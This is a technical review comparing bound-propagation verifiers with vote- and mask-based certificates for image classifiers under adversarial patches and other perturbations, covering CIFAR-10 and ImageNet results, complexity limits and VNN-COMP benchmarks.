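The last difference is in how pixels are counted. Levine and Feizi count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values change. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out that Chiang and colleagues' formula assumes pictures with a single value per pixel. If Chiang and colleagues applied it unchanged to CIFAR-10, their "ten pixels" were ten colour values, enough to recolour only three pixels freely. The CIFAR-10 columns would then show ablation certifying against a stronger attack than intervals did, so ablation's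 true lead would be larger than the table shows.

### Patches that are not square

Chiang and colleagues also took networks trained against square patches and certified them against other shapes. The table shows their results for shapes of 25 pixels. The last two columns come from applying Levine and Feizi's strip theorem to the same kinds of shape on CIFAR-10, with strips four pixels wide. The lead does not include the extra vote that may be needed to break a tie.

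| Shape | Intervals, MNIST | Intervals, CIFAR-10 | Strips reached, of 32 | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 59.7% | 30.3% | 8 | 16 |
| Diamond, 7 pixels across | 53.6% | 30.1% | 10 | 20 |
| Parallelogram, each row shifted by one pixel | 55.2% | 30.7% | 12 | 24 |
| Vertical line | 32.4% (line) | 29.0% (line) | 4 | 8 |
| Horizontal line | 32.4% (line) | 29.0% (line) | 28 | 56 (impossible) |

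On CIFAR-10, the interval certificates transfer well. The worst result was 25.1%, for rectangles, some of which had slightly more than 25 pixels. On digits, the loss for a line was 27 points. Part of that loss may be real vulnerability rather than a loose bound, since a line 25 pixels long can cross a whole digit or add a new stroke.

For a vote certificate, only the width of the shape matters. A picture certified against the 5 by 5 square is also certified, without running the network again, against every shape up to five pixels wide, including a full-height band of 160 pixels. But strip voting fails against the horizontal line, as it does against the wide patches that Metzen and Yatsura tested, even though the line has less than a sixth of the band's area. Intervals show no such sharp drop, but they start from a much lower certified accuracy. A defender who knows that stickers will be roughly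 square loses little by using strips, but one who expects tape across a sign would do better with another design.

### Attempts since 2020

Nobody appears to have repeated the patch comparison with current certified training methods and verifiers. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues, who work on voting defences, still wrote that interval propagation can certify only low-resolution images.

The closest thing to a new attempt is *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026). It divides an image of a digit into fixed groups of four pixels and lets the attacker alter one group. The method relaxes this by letting the attacker spread a limited total change across all the groups, so one calculation replaces a separate check of each group. That calculation is a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices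 that usually gives tighter bounds than bound propagation but runs more slowly. On an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the method verified 91 of 100 digits.

That figure is weak evidence about the 2020 results. The attacker could change a group by an l2 distance of at most 0.1, while a real sticker can change four pixels by up to 2. A real sticker can also overlap several groups, and the verifier considered only one rival label. Nakagawa and colleagues say they avoid listing positions because the computation grows exponentially with the number of positions. For a single patch, though, listing takes only one calculation per position, which Chiang and colleagues found tolerable when certifying.

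Sparse attacks have received more attention. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended the first-layer bound to handle colour pictures and to account for how far each pixel can actually change, since a black pixel can only get brighter. On a CIFAR-10 network not trained for the bound, the extended bound still verified no pictures against one changed pixel, although an exact verifier had shown that 61 of the 70 correctly classified pictures were safe. Chiang and colleagues' 40% for one pixel therefore depended on training the network for the bound.

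*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) applies branch and bound to the choice of pixels. Its verifier splits the attacks into cases, for example by assuming the attacker has changed a particular pixel, which leaves fewer pixels unknown and tightens the bounds at every layer. It can also require some of the changed pixels to lie in a chosen set, which covers many combinations at once. An exact solver handles the remaining cases. Against five changed pixels, the verifier settled 641 of 740 pictures of digits and clothing for which no attack was known, compared with 375 for the best earlier tool.

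These results roughly update the MNIST comparison. Against four changed pixels, Deng and colleagues verified between 70 and 87 of 100 digits, depending on the network. Randomized ablation certified 79.1% in 2020, so the two are about level. At six pixels, Deng and colleagues' range falls to between 13 and 55, while ablation certifies more than half of the digits even at eight. Much of the fall comes from the networks rather than the verifier, because known six-pixel attacks succeed on 31 to 54 of the digits. Given these results, the 2020 interval result of 86.8% at ten pixels looks surprisingly high. Chiang and colleagues' training may explain it, but it should be the first number checked in a rerun.

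Almost no results exist for photographs. Deng and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 images with three changed pixels and verified four of the five that were still candidates for verification.

### What a fair rerun would need

A rerun of the interval method would need the newer training losses that combine attacks with bounds, adapted to boxes under a patch. *CTBENCH* supplies tuned versions of several of these losses for l-infinity attacks. The rerun would also need a stronger verifier after training, which would be slow because there are so many patch positions to check. If every position took the 5.7 seconds that beta-CROWN averaged per property on one CIFAR-10 network, a single picture would take about 75 minutes for each rival label. In practice, the rerun would have to certify most positions with faster bounds first.

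The structural side should also use a stronger method than strip voting from 2020, such as Metzen and Yatsura's tighter vote rule or Xiang and colleagues' double-masking. Both sides would need the same test pictures and patch shapes, and similar effort on tuning. The experimenters should separately report the computation used for training, certification and ordinary use. They should run each method once with the same network and once with the best network it can handle, since the ability to use a better network is an advantage of structural certificates. For sparse attacks, they would also have to count whole colour pixels and choose the number of visible pixels separately for each attack size.

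Better interval training would probably raise the 30.3% on CIFAR-10, but matching even the 2020 voting results would take another 27 points. Interval training gives almost the same clean accuracy against l-infinity attacks of 8/255 as it did against patches, and the best certified accuracy of ReLU networks against those l-infinity attacks has risen by less than four points since 2018.

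## Why structural certificates reach large models

The patch comparisons between intervals and votes use pictures of at most 32 by 32 pixels. In 2020, Levine and Feizi also applied strip voting to ImageNet and certified 13.9% of the pictures. They quoted Chiang and colleagues' own judgement that the interval method was "unlikely to scale to ImageNet". Structural defences have since raised the certified share to about 65%. Meanwhile, the vision transformers in the 2025 verification competition had fewer than 80,000 weights, about a thousandth as many as the transformers that patch defences use.

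Scaling to a large model can mean finishing the calculation, getting a bound tight enough to certify anything, or keeping the network accurate. Tightness explains more of the difference in scaling between structural and bound-propagation certificates than compute does.

### Finishing the calculation

A structural certificate requires running the network a fixed number of times. PatchCleanser with 36 masks, for example, needs 666 runs to certify a picture. Doubling the number of layers makes each run slower but leaves the number of runs at 666. According to Zhou and colleagues, PatchCleanser takes 38 to 40 GPU-hours to certify the whole ImageNet validation set, or just under three seconds for each of its 50,000 pictures.

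Interval arithmetic could certify ImageNet pictures with even less computation than PatchCleanser if its bounds were tight enough, but on an ordinary deep network they would almost certainly be too loose to certify anything. Suppose the verifier lets every pixel under one of PatchCleanser's masks range from black to white and holds the other pixels fixed. Every permitted patch fits under at least one mask, so 36 such calculations cover every attack. Each takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, so the total is about 72 runs, a ninth of what PatchCleanser needs.

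Tighter bounds take more computation. Before CROWN can replace a ReLU with straight lines, it needs the range of that neuron's input. If it computes these ranges by backward passes, every layer needs its own pass through all the layers before it. A network with 50 layers then takes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 steps from layer to layer, instead of 50. A complete verifier may also have to split the problem on every neuron whose sign is uncertain. With 100 such neurons, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰.

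No complete verifier is likely to avoid this growth on every network. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, the paper that introduced an early verifier called Reluplex proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron

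ReLU(b − a − c)

outputs 0 when this clause holds and 1 when it fails. With one neuron of this kind per clause, the network can subtract their sum from 1, and the result reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Two more neurons per variable can detect inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that quickly settled every question about such networks would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

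This is the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Half of the puzzles have a solution. Three tools correctly determined whether each puzzle had a solution within the time limit, including the competition's winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines alpha-CROWN and beta-CROWN. Another tool, PyRAT, found solutions to all 50 solvable puzzles but proved only nine of the other 50 unsolvable.

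The NP-completeness of exact verification does not slow interval propagation or CROWN, which stay fast by sometimes failing to certify a safe picture. Vote counting makes the same trade-off, because deciding exactly whether a sticker can overturn a strip vote would require solving the hard problem for the strips that the sticker touches. The complexity result therefore separates complete from incomplete verifiers and gives no reason to prefer vote counting to interval propagation.

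### Memory on several graphics cards

Verifiers often run out of memory before they run out of time. A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons takes about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, and CROWN needs further matrices of coefficients. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two techniques from the training of large models to split the memory use across two graphics cards.

In one of them, each card stores half of every weight matrix. The cards assemble a layer's full matrix just before they need it and discard it afterwards. This changes where the weights are stored but not the arithmetic, so the bounds were identical to those from a single card. On wide fully connected networks, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%.

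Splitting the weights no longer saved memory in branch and bound, where the verifier keeps an adjustable slope for each neuron in each case it is working on. These slopes take far more memory than the weights. For a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, they took about 1.5 gigabytes when the verifier handled 4,096 cases at once, and splitting the weights raised peak memory slightly. Handling 512 cases at once cut the peak to 212 megabytes, so a verifier can also save memory by working more slowly.

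Vorobyov and Ilyushin want to split the slopes across cards next. That would help with networks that slightly exceed one card's memory, but the worst case would still be exponential, because each additional neuron can double the number of cases while a second card at most doubles the capacity.

### Getting a bound that certifies something

A sticker reaches the same number of votes whether the base classifier has five layers or five hundred, but the error in a propagated bound usually grows with depth. Take a layer that turns x₁ and x₂ into

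y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

Two such layers in a row return the original values, so the true ranges don't grow no matter how many times the network repeats the pair. But interval arithmetic widens both ranges by a factor of √2 at every layer, so they are 32 times too wide after ten layers and 33 million times too wide after 50.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a similar effect on real networks. Their other technique splits the calculation between the two cards, which halved peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes in one test. To avoid extra communication, it uses intervals instead of CROWN for the neurons inside the split sections. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers, the bounds matched ordinary CROWN almost perfectly. The bounds for deeper networks were also valid, but the lower bound was off by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

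CROWN makes no error on the layers with √2, because they are linear, but the ReLUs in a real network set a limit on it too. In the earlier example with two pixels, the true smallest gap was 0.5, and CROWN with the best slopes proved only −0.5. No better choice of lines would help. The neuron h₂ ranges from −2 to 2, and any convex region that contains its ReLU over this range also contains the straight line between the endpoints. On that line, an input of 1 gives an output of 1.5. The pixel changes x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1 make h₁ equal 0 and h₂ equal 1, so the relaxed gap there is

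3·0 − 4·1.5 + 5.5 = −0.5.

Any method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region must allow this point. This limit is known as the convex relaxation barrier, after the 2019 paper *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. In its experiments, even the best enclosures of this kind hardly narrowed the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. The barrier does not apply to branch and bound, which proved the exact 0.5 in the example.

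Enclosing several neurons jointly also overcomes this limit. In the example, a joint region for h₁ and h₂ would give 0.5 as well, because it would exclude impossible combinations. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev have proved that joint convex relaxations are incomplete too, even if each one is as tight as possible for a fixed number of neurons and layers. For example, let x lie between −1 and 1, and let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). At least one of them is always zero, so min(a, b) is always zero. The smallest convex region that contains every possible pair is a triangle, which includes the impossible pair a = b = 0.5. If the verifier passes this triangle to a later layer that computes min(a, b), it gets an upper bound of 0.5 instead of zero. Relaxing both layers together would fix this case, but for any fixed number of layers, the relaxation is still inexact on some networks. Splitting the inputs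 into enough pieces restores completeness.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any network that classifies as few as three points, there is some consistent robustness requirement on those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. But the same three researchers had earlier shown that a ReLU network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired and still have nearly exact interval bounds. Their existence proof does not guarantee that such a network is of practical size or that training will find it.

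These theorems don't rule out certifying a large, accurate network from its weights, but they imply that either the verifier must split the problem or the weights must suit the relaxation. So far, using certified training to get suitable weights has reduced clean accuracy.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The published ImageNet results are for patches of almost the same relative size. Levine and Feizi's 42 by 42 patch covers 2.0% of a 299 by 299 pixel image, and the 32 by 32 patch in later work covers 2.0% of a 224 by 224 image. The table gives the results in percent.

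| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strip voting, Levine and Feizi | 44.6 | 13.9 |
| PatchGuard | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| Strip voting, ResNet-50 with better training | 51.5 | 18.3 |
| Strip voting, small vision transformer (ViT-S) | 63.5 | 31.6 |
| Strip voting, larger vision transformer (ViT-B) | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| PatchCURE, vision transformer | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6 | 53.0 |
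| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer with Greedy Cutout | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| CertMask, vision transformer | 84.5 | 75.5 (proof missing) |

The figures for PatchGuard and the later strip-voting rows come from *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, by Salman, Jain and colleagues. The PatchCURE figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who reran it, and the PatchCleanser and CertMask figures come from Lyu and colleagues. Greedy Cutout is a training method that hides parts of the pictures.

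Lost clean accuracy is now barely an objection to structural certificates. PatchCleanser's transformer is 84.8% accurate without the defence and 83.9% with it. Most of the improvement in certified accuracy came from replacing strips with masks. With ResNets, switching from strip voting to PatchCleanser added about 35 points, although PatchCleanser's ResNet was more accurate to begin with. Replacing that ResNet with a transformer added another nine points.

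### Why transformers helped

Transformers made a larger difference to strip voting. Salman and colleagues kept the strips 19 pixels wide and changed only the base classifier. The share of pictures certified was 13 percentage points higher with ViT-S than with ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size. Without a defence, ViT-S is less than four points more accurate than ResNet-50, so most of the gain must come from how well it classifies pictures with hidden pixels.

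A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token can use information from all the others. A convolutional network combines only neighbouring values at each layer, so it connects the top and bottom of a narrow strip only after many layers, which also process the blank area around the strip.

A transformer can also leave out tokens that contain only hidden pixels. With the usual squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a full picture has 196 tokens, and a strip 19 pixels wide usually touches only 28 of them. For 1,024 pictures, strip voting took 14 seconds with ViT-S and 149.5 seconds with ResNet-50. Salman and colleagues found that leaving out the fully hidden tokens barely changed accuracy. Dropping tokens therefore explains the gain in speed but not the gain in certified accuracy, which comes from how the transformer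 processes the remaining tokens.

### The missing proof for CertMask

CertMask's 75.5% would be the best result by more than ten points, but the published theorems do not support it. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, the defence uses masks of 48 by 48 pixels, placed so that six of them each hide the patch completely, wherever it is. Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 1,176 masks. The defence applies each mask to a separate copy of the picture and classifies every copy. If the copies disagree and one label appears exactly six times, it outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the most common label. The idea is that the six copies in which the patch is hidden keep the correct label while the attacker controls the rest.

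Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every patch position, but they do not prove that the labelling rule then recovers the correct label, and the rule can fail. Suppose the attacker uses a smaller sticker of 16 by 16 pixels, which the threat model also allows. About 24 masks now hide it, so "stop" appears at least 24 times. If the sticker changes the other 1,152 copies to "speed limit", no label appears exactly six times, and the defence outputs "speed limit".

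The 75.5% may still represent a weaker guarantee. If it counts the pictures that keep the correct label under each single mask, then any sticker that fools the remaining copies will make the copies disagree. That disagreement would justify a warning of tampering but would not recover the label. The highest proven figure for recovery in the table is 64.9%.

### When masks hide the evidence

Structural certificates can also be easy to compute but nearly useless. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Without a defence, the ResNet-50 classified 99.2% of the signs correctly, but PatchCleanser certified only 4.8%.

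Most of the evidence that identifies a traffic sign is in its centre. On a smaller network, a mask at the border caused an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four central masks caused 50% to 59%. With the digits hidden, signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate. The count of affected copies was as exact as on ImageNet, but the certificate requires the label to stay correct under every pair of masks, and the classifier could not meet that condition.

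Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on pictures partly hidden by the same pairs of masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, and clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The improvement over PatchCleanser as its designers use it is smaller, because they also train on partly hidden pictures and the 4.8% network had no such training. PatchCleanser's theorem applies to any classifier, but a useful certified accuracy may require one trained for the masks. This is a milder version of the problem that certified training addresses for bounds. Training for the masks lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points here, compared with almost 20 for the best certified training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

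### The largest networks that verifiers handle

VNN-COMP 2025 gives the best overview of what bound propagation could do by July 2025. The table shows alpha-beta-CROWN's results on six of the competition's benchmarks. The inputs column gives the number of input values that can vary.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 18 |
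| Image generators with a second network that checks them | up to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| ResNet on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 200 |
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 200 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 200 |

VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, shows that size alone does not make a network impossible to verify. But the achievement is smaller than the number of weights suggests, because about three quarters of them belong to a single fully connected layer. The properties also range from changing one randomly chosen pixel to changing all pixels slightly. A change to one pixel reaches only a few neurons in the early layers, so most ranges in those layers have zero width. Therefore, 17 proofs out of 18 do not mean that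 the verifier could certify 94% of ImageNet pictures against a standard whole-image attack. The other networks with tens of millions of weights have at most five inputs that vary.

On the ResNets, which are a more realistic test, the verifier settled 65% and 88% of the cases within 100 seconds per case. These percentages understate its ability because the benchmarks' designers, who also develop alpha-beta-CROWN, had removed the images that plain CROWN could already certify.

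The transformers look far weaker. They have two or three layers, and the benchmark's designers replaced one standard operation with a simpler one to make verification easier. Both networks were trained adversarially and reached only about 60% clean accuracy. The attack could change each colour value by at most 1/255. After the designers had removed the easy pictures and most of those with known attacks, alpha-beta-CROWN proved robustness for 125 of 200 pictures. One difficulty is that attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so every product needs its own relaxation. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, branch and bound needed about a gigabyte of memory for one of these networks, which has only 0.3 megabytes of weights.

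ViT-B, the larger transformer in Salman and colleagues' tests, has about 86 million weights, more than a thousand times as many as the tiny transformers. But the two results concern different attacks, and structural certificates reach large models only for attacks that leave part of the input unchanged. A change of 1/255 to every pixel affects every vote and every masked copy, so strip voting and PatchCleanser could not certify even the tiny transformers against it.

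### The cost of every prediction

With bound propagation, the deployed network still classifies each picture in one run, while most structural defences need extra computation for every prediction, even when nobody has attacked the picture.

Plain strip voting on ImageNet needs 224 runs per picture. Salman and colleagues reduced the computation by using only every tenth strip and dropping hidden tokens. ViT-B then took 3.2 seconds for 1,024 pictures, compared with 0.95 seconds without a defence, and certified accuracy against the 2% patch fell by only 1.4 points, to 36.9%. PatchCleanser reaches higher accuracy but needs at least 36 runs per picture, and more when predictions on the masked copies differ.

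CertMask was meant to need fewer model runs than PatchCleanser, since its number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square. But CertMask's 1,176 masks require 1,176 runs, more than the 666 that PatchCleanser needs in its worst case.

Computation grows much faster with the number of patches. To recover the label after a two-patch attack, a double-masking defence has to consider combinations of up to four masks, and 36 masks give 66,711 such combinations. Certified accuracy also falls, because the classifier must recognize the picture with four regions hidden. Zhou and colleagues' results imply that PatchCURE, which certifies 53.4% of ImageNet pictures against one 32-pixel patch, would certify only 15.6% against two. So structural certificates also face a combinatorial problem, but it comes from the attack rather than the size of the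 network.

### Whether the architecture is the obstacle

Supporters of bound propagation can reply that verifiers struggle mainly because the networks were not designed for verification, and that a better architecture might remove the difficulty. LipNeXt partly supports this reply. With up to 2 billion weights, it certifies ImageNet pictures in a single run against small changes to the whole image. But its certificates rely on a limit, fixed in advance, on how far its layers can stretch distances. LipNeXt shows that a large network can have a useful certificate without votes or masks, but it does not show whether a verifier could compute one for a large network without such a limit.

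The patch results count against the reply. PatchCleanser gets its best certificates from an ordinary vision transformer, the type of network that is hardest to verify. Its certified accuracy differs by nine points between the ResNet and the transformer, but architecture affects it only through the labels the network gives to masked pictures. A verifier that propagates bounds has to follow every multiplication inside the network, so an operation that is hard to relax can ruin the certificate even if the network is robust. For patches, then, architecture seems to be an obstacle mainly because bound propagation depends on the weights.

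A direct test would certify a transformer of ViT-B's size against a 32 by 32 patch anywhere in an ImageNet picture, using a sound verifier and no votes or masks. If more than 65% of the pictures were certified and clean accuracy was over 80%, structural defences would lose their main advantage, because this network would also need only one run per prediction. A smaller experiment could test the reply about architecture by training several kinds of network to the same clean accuracy and bounding them all with the same verifier against the same patches. If one design gave tight bounds without losing accuracy as it grew, the reply would be right. Failure on every design would be weaker evidence, since a better design might still exist. Ruling that out would take a theorem that every sufficiently accurate network of practical size has loose bounds, and the known barriers do not establish this.

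## Which attacks and properties each kind can express

For threats other than a single sticker, a defender must first check whether either kind of certificate can describe the attack. A structural certificate requires an attack that reaches only some of the evidence, and the designer must be able to calculate a limit on that reach without using the weights. The evidence may be strips, features or masked copies of a picture, or other units such as words or training examples. Bound propagation requires a set of inputs that boxes or linear constraints can enclose, and an output condition made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

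The second rule covers many kinds of properties. The annual verification competition uses a language called VNN-LIB, in which each file describes a counterexample, an input from the permitted set whose outputs break the requirement. The property holds if the verifier proves that no such input exists. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the first version of the language could not describe properties that apply the same network more than once. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds support for these properties, and for properties of several networks and of hidden layers. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition now have a version in the new language.

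A verifier may be unable to solve a problem that it can express. For bound propagation, the usual obstacle is that the bounds are too loose, while for vote counting it is often that the attack can affect every vote.

### Why votes fail against whole-image changes

An l-infinity attack may change every pixel, so a vote certificate is impossible however small the changes are. The vote-margin theorem requires the true label to lead by more than 2Δ votes, where Δ is now the largest number of votes an attack can affect. In a defence with n votes, every vote depends on some pixels, so Δ = n and the true label needs a lead of more than 2n. Its lead can't exceed n, even when the vote is unanimous.

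Metzen and Yatsura's tighter rule, which counts only the votes the attack cannot reach, also fails because there are no such votes and the condition becomes 0 > 0 + n.

No other rule based only on the votes could succeed either. Take a photograph of a stop sign and a second picture in which every pixel differs from it by one step. No strip of the second picture is identical to the same strip of the first, so there is some base classifier that labels every strip of the first picture "stop" and every strip of the second "speed limit". The vote on the photograph is unanimous and the attack still succeeds. A theorem that holds for any base classifier has to hold for this one. (Randomized smoothing escapes the argument because the same noisy copy can come from either picture.)

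Double-masking has a similar problem when an attack changes every pixel. The mask would have to cover the whole picture, and the classifier would have to recognize the stop sign in a blank image.

This does not mean that a real voting classifier is vulnerable. Propagating the small pixel ranges through the base classifier might prove that most of its votes cannot change, but that proof would depend on the base classifier's weights.

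The same inequality also limits which milder attacks the defence can certify against, because a lead of more than 2Δ is possible only if the attack reaches fewer than half of the votes. With 32 strips, each four pixels wide, a sticker p pixels wide reaches p + 3 strips. The widest sticker the defence can certify against is therefore 12 pixels wide, or 13 if the true label wins ties.

### Several patches and unknown sizes

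Two 5 by 5 stickers placed far enough apart can reach 16 of the 32 strips, twice as many as one sticker, so they can turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. Narrower strips or more accurate classifiers can raise this limit but not remove it. *PatchDEMUX* builds on single-label defences and can handle several patches only if the underlying defence can.

Bound propagation can describe two stickers as a list of boxes, one for each pair of positions. On a 32 by 32 picture, a 5 by 5 sticker has 784 possible positions, so two stickers have about 307,000 pairs of positions, and each box leaves up to 50 pixels free instead of 25. A single box containing all these attacks would be useless because it would leave every pixel free.

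If the defender doesn't know the size of the sticker, voting has an advantage over masking. The votes do not depend on the sticker, so the verifier can count them once and work out the largest sticker that each picture withstands. With 26 strips for "stop" and 6 for "speed limit", the lead of 20 is enough for any sticker up to six pixels wide. PatchGuard removes a window whose size must be chosen before it classifies anything, and a larger window removes more useful evidence. When Zhou and colleagues reran it on ImageNet with a vision transformer, its clean accuracy was 69.4% with a window for a 1% patch and 68.5% with one for a 3% patch, while plain voting stayed at 70.3%. Bound propagation needs new boxes and another run of the verifier for each new size, and a network trained for small stickers may be hard to bound against large ones.

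### Brightness, rotation and camera movement

Some changes alter the whole picture but depend on only a few numbers. A uniform change in brightness adds the same amount b to every pixel, so the verifier can add a layer before the network's first layer to compute the brightened picture from b. The problem then has one input instead of thousands. A change in contrast multiplies every pixel by the same factor and can be handled the same way.

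A certificate against a uniform change b to every pixel can be much easier to obtain than one against an l-infinity attack of the same size. Consider a neuron that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour. If an attacker can change each pixel separately by up to ten steps, the neuron's value can move by up to 20. If every pixel changes by the same ten steps, the value stays the same because b cancels. Linear bounds in b preserve this cancellation, but intervals that start from the separate pixels lose it.

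Rotation and zoom also have few parameters, but the pixels do not depend on them linearly. Each pixel of a rotated picture is a mixture of several original pixels, and the mixture changes with the angle. A verifier can divide the range of angles into short pieces and put a box around all the pictures in each piece, but the pieces have to be very short. Rotating a 32 by 32 picture by one degree moves its corners by about 0.4 pixels, so a pixel on a sharp edge there can change by roughly 100 of the 255 steps. A tenth of a degree still allows a change of about ten steps, more than the usual l-infinity limit of eight.

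Another approach is to train a network to produce the changed pictures. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator shears a handwritten digit and a classifier reads the result. The verifier treats the two networks as one and lets the generator's description of the distortion vary within a small region. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce from that region, but not real distortions that the generator draws badly. A different benchmark, MetaRoom, concerns tiny camera movements in indoor scenes, with 20 labels and networks of up to 7.4 million weights.

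Vote counting cannot cover these changes because they affect nearly every strip, but a classifier can be designed to give a different guarantee for some of them. If it first subtracts each picture's average brightness, a uniform brightness change has no effect on its output, whatever the weights, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. This guarantee depends on the exact form of the change, and would not hold if the change brightened one half of the picture more than the other.

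### l2 balls

An l2 limit allows any picture within a ball around the original, and a box approximates a ball badly. CROWN computes the exact minimum of its final linear bound over the ball, but it chooses the lines that replace the ReLUs using a separate range for each neuron, and these ranges together form a box.

Suppose a network sums the ReLUs of 100 inputs, and the input vector has l2 norm at most 1. The true maximum is 10, reached when every input is 0.1. Each input alone can range from −1 to 1, so CROWN's upper line for each ReLU is (x + 1)/2. These lines add up to 50 plus half the sum of the inputs, which is at most 10. CROWN's bound is therefore 55, more than five times the true maximum, even though its last step handles the l2 constraint exactly.

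The affine-image method of Chiu and colleagues draws the lines for tilted shapes instead, and searches for new slopes rather than keeping the ones alpha-CROWN would choose for a box. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an l2 limit of 32/255, alpha-CROWN verified 0.5% of the pictures, the earlier ellipsoid method 9%, and beta-CROWN 12.5%. The new method verified 39.5%, or 49% with branch and bound. Attacks put the upper limit for any verifier at 63.5%.

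Most of the failure on l2 balls was therefore the verifier's and not the network's, although the network in this test is still small.

### More than one label

The usual certificate guarantees a single label, but many systems return several labels, a ranked list or a map of the scene. Bound propagation can handle these outputs mostly by changing the output condition, while structural methods need a new counting argument for each kind of output.

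*PatchDEMUX* handles pictures that contain several objects by treating each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and applying an existing patch defence to each. Suppose a picture contains a person, a bicycle and a dog, and the defence certifies "yes" for the person and the dog and "no" for every absent object except a car. An attack might hide the bicycle and add a car, but the answer will still include the person and the dog, with at most one false label. Certified recall, the guaranteed share of real objects found, is 2/3. Certified precision, the guaranteed share of reported objects that are real, is also 2/3.

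These figures assume that the attacker can break every uncertified answer at once. If a sticker can hide the bicycle only when placed on the left side of the picture and add the car only when placed on the right, a single small sticker cannot do both. *PatchDEMUX* includes a second procedure that uses the vulnerable positions to rule out such combinations. With PatchCleanser as the underlying defence, it reached a certified average precision (a summary of precision over different levels of recall) of 44.9% on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Without an attack, it reached 85.3%, compared with 91.1% for an undefended network. About half of the defended network's performance is not guaranteed under attack, but the defence lowers average precision without an attack by only about six points.

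For a ranked list, the requirement is that the true label stays among the top k. The counting that Zhou and colleagues use in CostCert, as in the "panda" example, follows a general rule. Let m(c) be the number of votes for the true label that the sticker can't reach, and let c₁, …, cₖ be the k rivals with the most such votes. The true label stays in the top k if

max(0, m(c) − m(c₁)) + … + max(0, m(c) − m(cₖ)) > Δ

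for every position of the sticker. Each term is the number of votes that one rival needs to draw level. On ImageNet, the older separate comparisons amount to giving the attacker Δ votes for each of 999 rivals.

Correcting this made no difference for k = 1 but a large difference for longer lists. Against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, separate comparisons certified 52.1% of the pictures for the top five, while CostCert certified 66.4% from the same votes. Adding PatchGuard's masking to the separate comparisons raised their figure to 62.2% but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Double-masking cannot certify a top-five list, because its proof requires the true label to rank first on every masked copy.

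Bound propagation can express the top-k condition exactly, but doing so is unwieldy. A counterexample is an input for which k rivals all outscore the true label, and for the top five of 1,000 labels there are about eight trillion possible sets of five rivals. The verifier can instead bound the true label's lead over each rival and count how many leads might be negative. This is sound, but it may count rivals that no single attack could raise above the true label together, which is the error that CostCert removes.

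### Object detection and segmentation

A detector draws boxes around objects, and the number and position of the boxes can change. Kaulen and colleagues include a simplified version of the widely used detector YOLO as a benchmark for bound propagation. This version divides a picture of 52 by 52 pixels into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 845 in total. The property holds if, for every permitted change to the pixels, at least one box still predicts the right object with enough confidence. A counterexample must therefore make all 845 boxes fail, which can be written as a long list of conditions joined by "and". The property is easy to write, but the benchmark replaces most of the original detector with a much smaller network to make verification feasible.

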